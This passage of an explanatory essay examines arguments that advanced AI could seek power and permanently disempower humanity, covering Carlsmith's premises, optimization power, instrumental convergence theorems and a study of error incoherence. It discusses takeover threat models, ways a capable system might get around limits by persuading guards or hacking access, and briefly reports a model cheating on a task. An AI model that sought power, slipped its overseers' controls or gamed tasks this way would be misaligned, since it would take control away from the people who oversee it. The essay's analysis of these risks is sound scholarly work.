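Carlsmith then gives six premises about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties.
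2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
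6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation does not apply here, because all six premises concern the same three properties. Carlsmith's argument does not require superintelligence or AGI. Carlsmith also avoids "transformative AI", a term for AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, because it describes the result to be forecast rather than the cause. The systems do not have to resemble the paperclip maker, since their objectives may be complicated, short-term or vary with circumstances.

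The argument still assumes that talk of objectives and plans helps to predict what these systems do. Carlsmith says confusion about such concepts is one of the most likely ways the argument could mislead. It also assumes that planning systems will be useful enough for people to build. But a company could automate its chief executive's job with several programs, one proposing plans, another predicting earnings and a third predicting whether a panel of people would judge a plan legal and ethical. None of the programs would be trying to raise earnings. Carlsmith replies that the combination would itself be a planner with strategic awareness, but accepts that it would be a substantial comfort if such planners turned out not to be uniquely useful.

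Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of about 65 per cent. The premise looks stronger now, because OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for hacking, one of the abilities on Carlsmith's list, and because Astra can work alone for hours. Most of the remaining doubt concerns the premises about power-seeking.

### Optimization power

Yudkowsky proposed a different substitute in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, then count those at least as good, by its own ranking, as the outcome it got. The smaller that group is as a share of all the outcomes, the smaller the target the agent hit. Its optimization power, in bits, is

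log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved).

Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent gets its fourth favourite. Four outcomes are at least that good, and 1,024 ÷ 4 is 256, or 2⁸, so the agent has exerted 8 bits of optimization power. Each further bit halves the number of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent gets.

A high score on this measure does not imply approval, since an agent that ranks human misery highest can score as well as one that ranks it lowest. The measure is similar to Legg and Hutter's definition, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) calls the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. But the measure assumes that the agent has a preference ranking and that someone can identify it. If preferences could be chosen to fit the outcome, any sequence of 30 coin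 tosses would be a one-in-a-billion success for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky proposes inferring the preferences from some of the evidence and testing them on the rest. Assuming that a mind is at work has to improve the predictions enough to justify the added complexity. If a coin always lands heads, for instance, it is simpler to say so than to suppose that the coin wants to land heads.

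A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes an AI that wants only to prevent a certain coin from landing heads on its next toss. It vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere to power an endless search for evidence that the coin might have survived. The AI still scores at most about one bit, because about half of the possible outcomes were as good by its own ranking. This is a serious weakness in a measure of danger, because the paperclip maker is dangerous mainly for its side effects, which the score does not include.

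### Capability and power

Another commenter on the same essay imagines a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now bring about far more than Einstein could, but nobody would call the idiot more intelligent. A third describes the opposite case, a vastly intelligent AI on a disk. It has plenty of sensors and can think about what it would do, but it has no means of affecting the world.

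The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a similar distinction between capability, what a system can do, and power, how far it can change the world around it. The claim that an AI would be hard to control then assumes both that the system is very capable and that its capability turns into power. People can therefore reduce the danger without making systems less capable or improving their goals. They can withhold money, authority and access to equipment, much as a bank limits what a brilliant new employee may sign.

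This approach assumes that people can limit a capable system's power, which may be hardest when the system has the abilities on Carlsmith's list. A persuasive machine can talk a guard into opening a door, and one skilled at hacking can obtain access that nobody meant to give. People also grant access by accident, as when a setup mistake connected Anthropic's test models to the internet. Distinguishing capability from power is still useful, because a system that does not seek more power can do only as much harm as its present power allows. Carlsmith adds that such a system will not try to keep its power when people take it away. The risk therefore depends largely on whether capable systems will seek power.

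### Do most goals give reasons to seek power?

Bostrom and Omohundro argued that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal, so an agent is likely to pursue them whatever it ultimately wants. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence, and their usual examples include survival, resources and the preservation of one's goals. The philosopher Christian Tarsney examines the case of power in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

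Tarsney models an agent that moves through a series of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. At each point, the more the agent can change the probabilities of the possible outcomes through its choices, the more power it has. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney assigns values to outcomes at random, favouring none in advance. He assumes that the agent chooses the option with the highest expected value.

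Suppose position B offers every option that position A does, and some others. An agent loses nothing by choosing B, and with some goals it gains, so an agent picked at random is more likely to choose B. If B also extends the range of options in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, an agent with any preferences will almost certainly choose it, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a surviving agent could presumably get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing, and it has other options too.

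Most real choices involve giving up some options to get others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent must choose between a veto and a push. The veto removes one outcome and gives each of the others a one-in-three chance. The push gives one outcome a chance of one in two and leaves the others with one in six each. If the agent values each outcome at either 0 or 1, the expected values are:

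| Agent | Veto | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Hates one outcome and likes the other three equally | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes one outcome and cares nothing for the other three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants the veto and the second wants the push. Nobody can rank the two options by power in a way that predicts which one an unknown agent will choose. Tarsney generalizes this example to prove that no ranking of all possible positions by power can reliably predict such choices.

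The prediction is better when absolute power is available. An agent of this kind can do no better than having the power to bring about any outcome with certainty, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. An AI with a good chance of controlling everything would therefore have a strong reason to try, unless it was already content or the attempt had very serious drawbacks. The theory predicts much less in a world of many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life.

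One agent can also gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them would get whatever topping they asked for. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza at the same time. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way.

### From wanting power to taking it all

David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* separates three claims that are easy to run together:

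1. Power would help agents achieve most goals.
2. Most intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. Most would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Tarsney's theorems support the first claim, and support the second for agents that maximise expected value. The risk argument depends on something like the third, for at least some of the systems people build. Thorstad points out that mild misalignment is not enough. An AI that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too much would have an undesirable goal but no obvious reason to take over the world. To have one, it would need to care far too little about humans losing power, or value some project so highly that the project outweighed that loss.

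Thorstad also criticises a well-known theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. In their example, an agent can enter a shutdown state, which it never leaves, or go into one of two rooms where it can move among several states. Of all the ways to redistribute the same rewards among the states, at least as many favour entering a room as favour shutdown, because a room has more states where a high reward might be.

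Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most ways of distributing the rewards favour going there. Either real agents would behave like this, which would give designers an easy way to make them safe, or they would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another. In the second case, the number of states is not a good guide to what agents would do, and it was not one in the original shutdown argument either.

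This is a strong objection to counting states, but it does not affect Tarsney's simplest result. An agent that stays out of Dreamland can presumably still count sheep, so it has every option that Dreamland offers, plus others.

A further objection to both theorems is that counting possible goals is a poor way to learn about actual ones, because training may make some goals far more likely than others. In Thorstad's example, he meets an old lady who needs help crossing the street, and he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of swaps that favour crime without making crime any more likely. Tarsney accepts that real systems might predictably have values that make them unwilling to seek power.

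The comparison with upbringing supports optimism about AI risk only if training is as reliable as Thorstad's moral education evidently was, and the evidence on how models behave is mixed.

### Do more capable systems pursue stable goals?

A machine that takes over the world to achieve a goal has to pursue that goal fairly consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models' failures become more consistent as the models become more capable. Carlsmith helps explain why this matters by distinguishing competent failures, such as a heat-seeking missile chasing the wrong target, from breakdowns, such as a nuclear plant melting down.

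They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts. Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is the error that comes from its answers differing between attempts. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has high bias, and one that picks a different option each time has high variance. They define

error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance).

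A score of 0 means that all of a model's error is consistent, and a score of 1 means that all of it is inconsistent.

The tests covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The models' errors became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. This pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy, so the fact that harder questions take longer does not seem to explain it alone.

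The effect of model size depended on the task. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as incoherent or more so, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. The models seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it.

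Averaging several answers made the errors more coherent, but an agent acting in the world often cannot undo its first attempt and try again. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

The measure supports this conclusion less strongly than its name suggests, because it is only the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has 30 units of error from bias and 10 from variance, and a large one has 4 and 6. Error-incoherence rises from 25 to 60 per cent, although the large model has less error of both kinds and might be much better at carrying out a long plan. The measure can also miss a consistent goal. If a student wanted to fail an exam and marked a different wrong answer at each attempt, much of the error would count as variance.

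The tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training had not rewarded the wrong thing in any important way. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, consistent errors would become the main kind as models improve. METR found that o3 cheated in every run of one task, which looks like an error of this sort. The models in the study also date from 2025, and newer agents work on much longer tasks.

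The study is therefore good evidence against the assumption that greater capability automatically brings single-minded pursuit of a goal. The story of the paperclip maker depends more on that assumption than Carlsmith's argument does, since his argument allows objectives to vary with circumstances. But Carlsmith's fifth premise still requires power-seeking, perhaps by many systems, to result in a permanent loss of control, and erratic systems seem less likely to bring that about.

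### Three premises under each definition

Without the word "intelligence", the standard argument has three premises: people can build such a system, it would be hard to control, and it could have harmful goals. As in Carlsmith's version, each premise assumes the ones before it. "Harmful" here means morally wrong and gravely damaging to humanity. The table uses an extreme case of each definition, except where the definition sets a threshold.

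| What the system has | Feasible | Hard to control | Could have harmful goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to achieve goals in many environments | Needs evidence: the ideal agent cannot run on any computer, but weaker ones might | Needs evidence: simple environments may supply most of a high score | Needs evidence: the definition leaves goals open |
| Skill in choosing means to given goals | Needs evidence: it may not reach a high level without the ability to judge goals | Needs evidence: depends on knowledge and access too | Needs evidence: depends on training |
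| Human-like intelligence that can revise its goals | Needs evidence: humans prove only that the human level is possible | Needs evidence: it might accept control | Needs evidence: reflection might lead to good or bad goals |
| Moral knowledge, and a will to act on it | Needs evidence: nobody has shown how to produce it | Needs evidence: it might resist people who are wrong | False by definition: it does what is right |
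| Adaptation with good results for everyone | Needs evidence: requires good values as well as skill | Needs evidence: it might defer to people | False by definition: its results are good |
| Conscious understanding | Needs evidence: Searle argues that no program is enough for it | Needs evidence: consciousness does not itself give power | Needs evidence: conscious beings can be kind or cruel |
| Performance that some audience values | Needs evidence, once someone states the standard | Needs evidence: depends on the standard | Needs evidence: the audience may value harm |
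| Success at tasks chosen because existing systems can do them | True by definition: such systems exist | Needs evidence: the tasks may have nothing to do with escaping control | Needs evidence: depends on the system |
| Better performance than humans at most economically valuable work | Needs evidence: present systems are uneven | Needs evidence: a good worker may still obey | Needs evidence: depends on training and use |
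| Advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness | Needs evidence: present systems may be close | Needs evidence: people or other systems might contain it | Needs evidence: depends on how well developers can shape objectives |
| Enough optimization power to get its way against everyone | Needs evidence: rivals and physical limits may prevent it | True by definition: it wins any conflict over control | Needs evidence: the measure allows any ranking of outcomes |

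The argument is valid in every row because each row uses the same definition in every premise. If all three premises are true of a system, building it carries some risk to humanity, though the argument does not establish how much. Häggström reads the conclusion as a claim that the probability of disaster is above zero, and warns that this does not mean the probability is very small.

In the two rows with a false premise, the argument is valid but unsound, so it cannot establish any risk. It does not establish safety either, because a dax with harmful goals would fall outside both definitions. In the other nine rows, the argument is sound if the evidence supports each premise that the definition leaves open.

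The argument becomes invalid when its premises come from different rows. Müller and Cannon accuse its defenders of taking the first two premises from the row about revising goals and the third from the row about choosing means. A cruder mixture would conclude that nobody can switch off a chatbot, by taking feasibility from the row about tasks that existing systems can do and difficulty of control from the row about optimization power.
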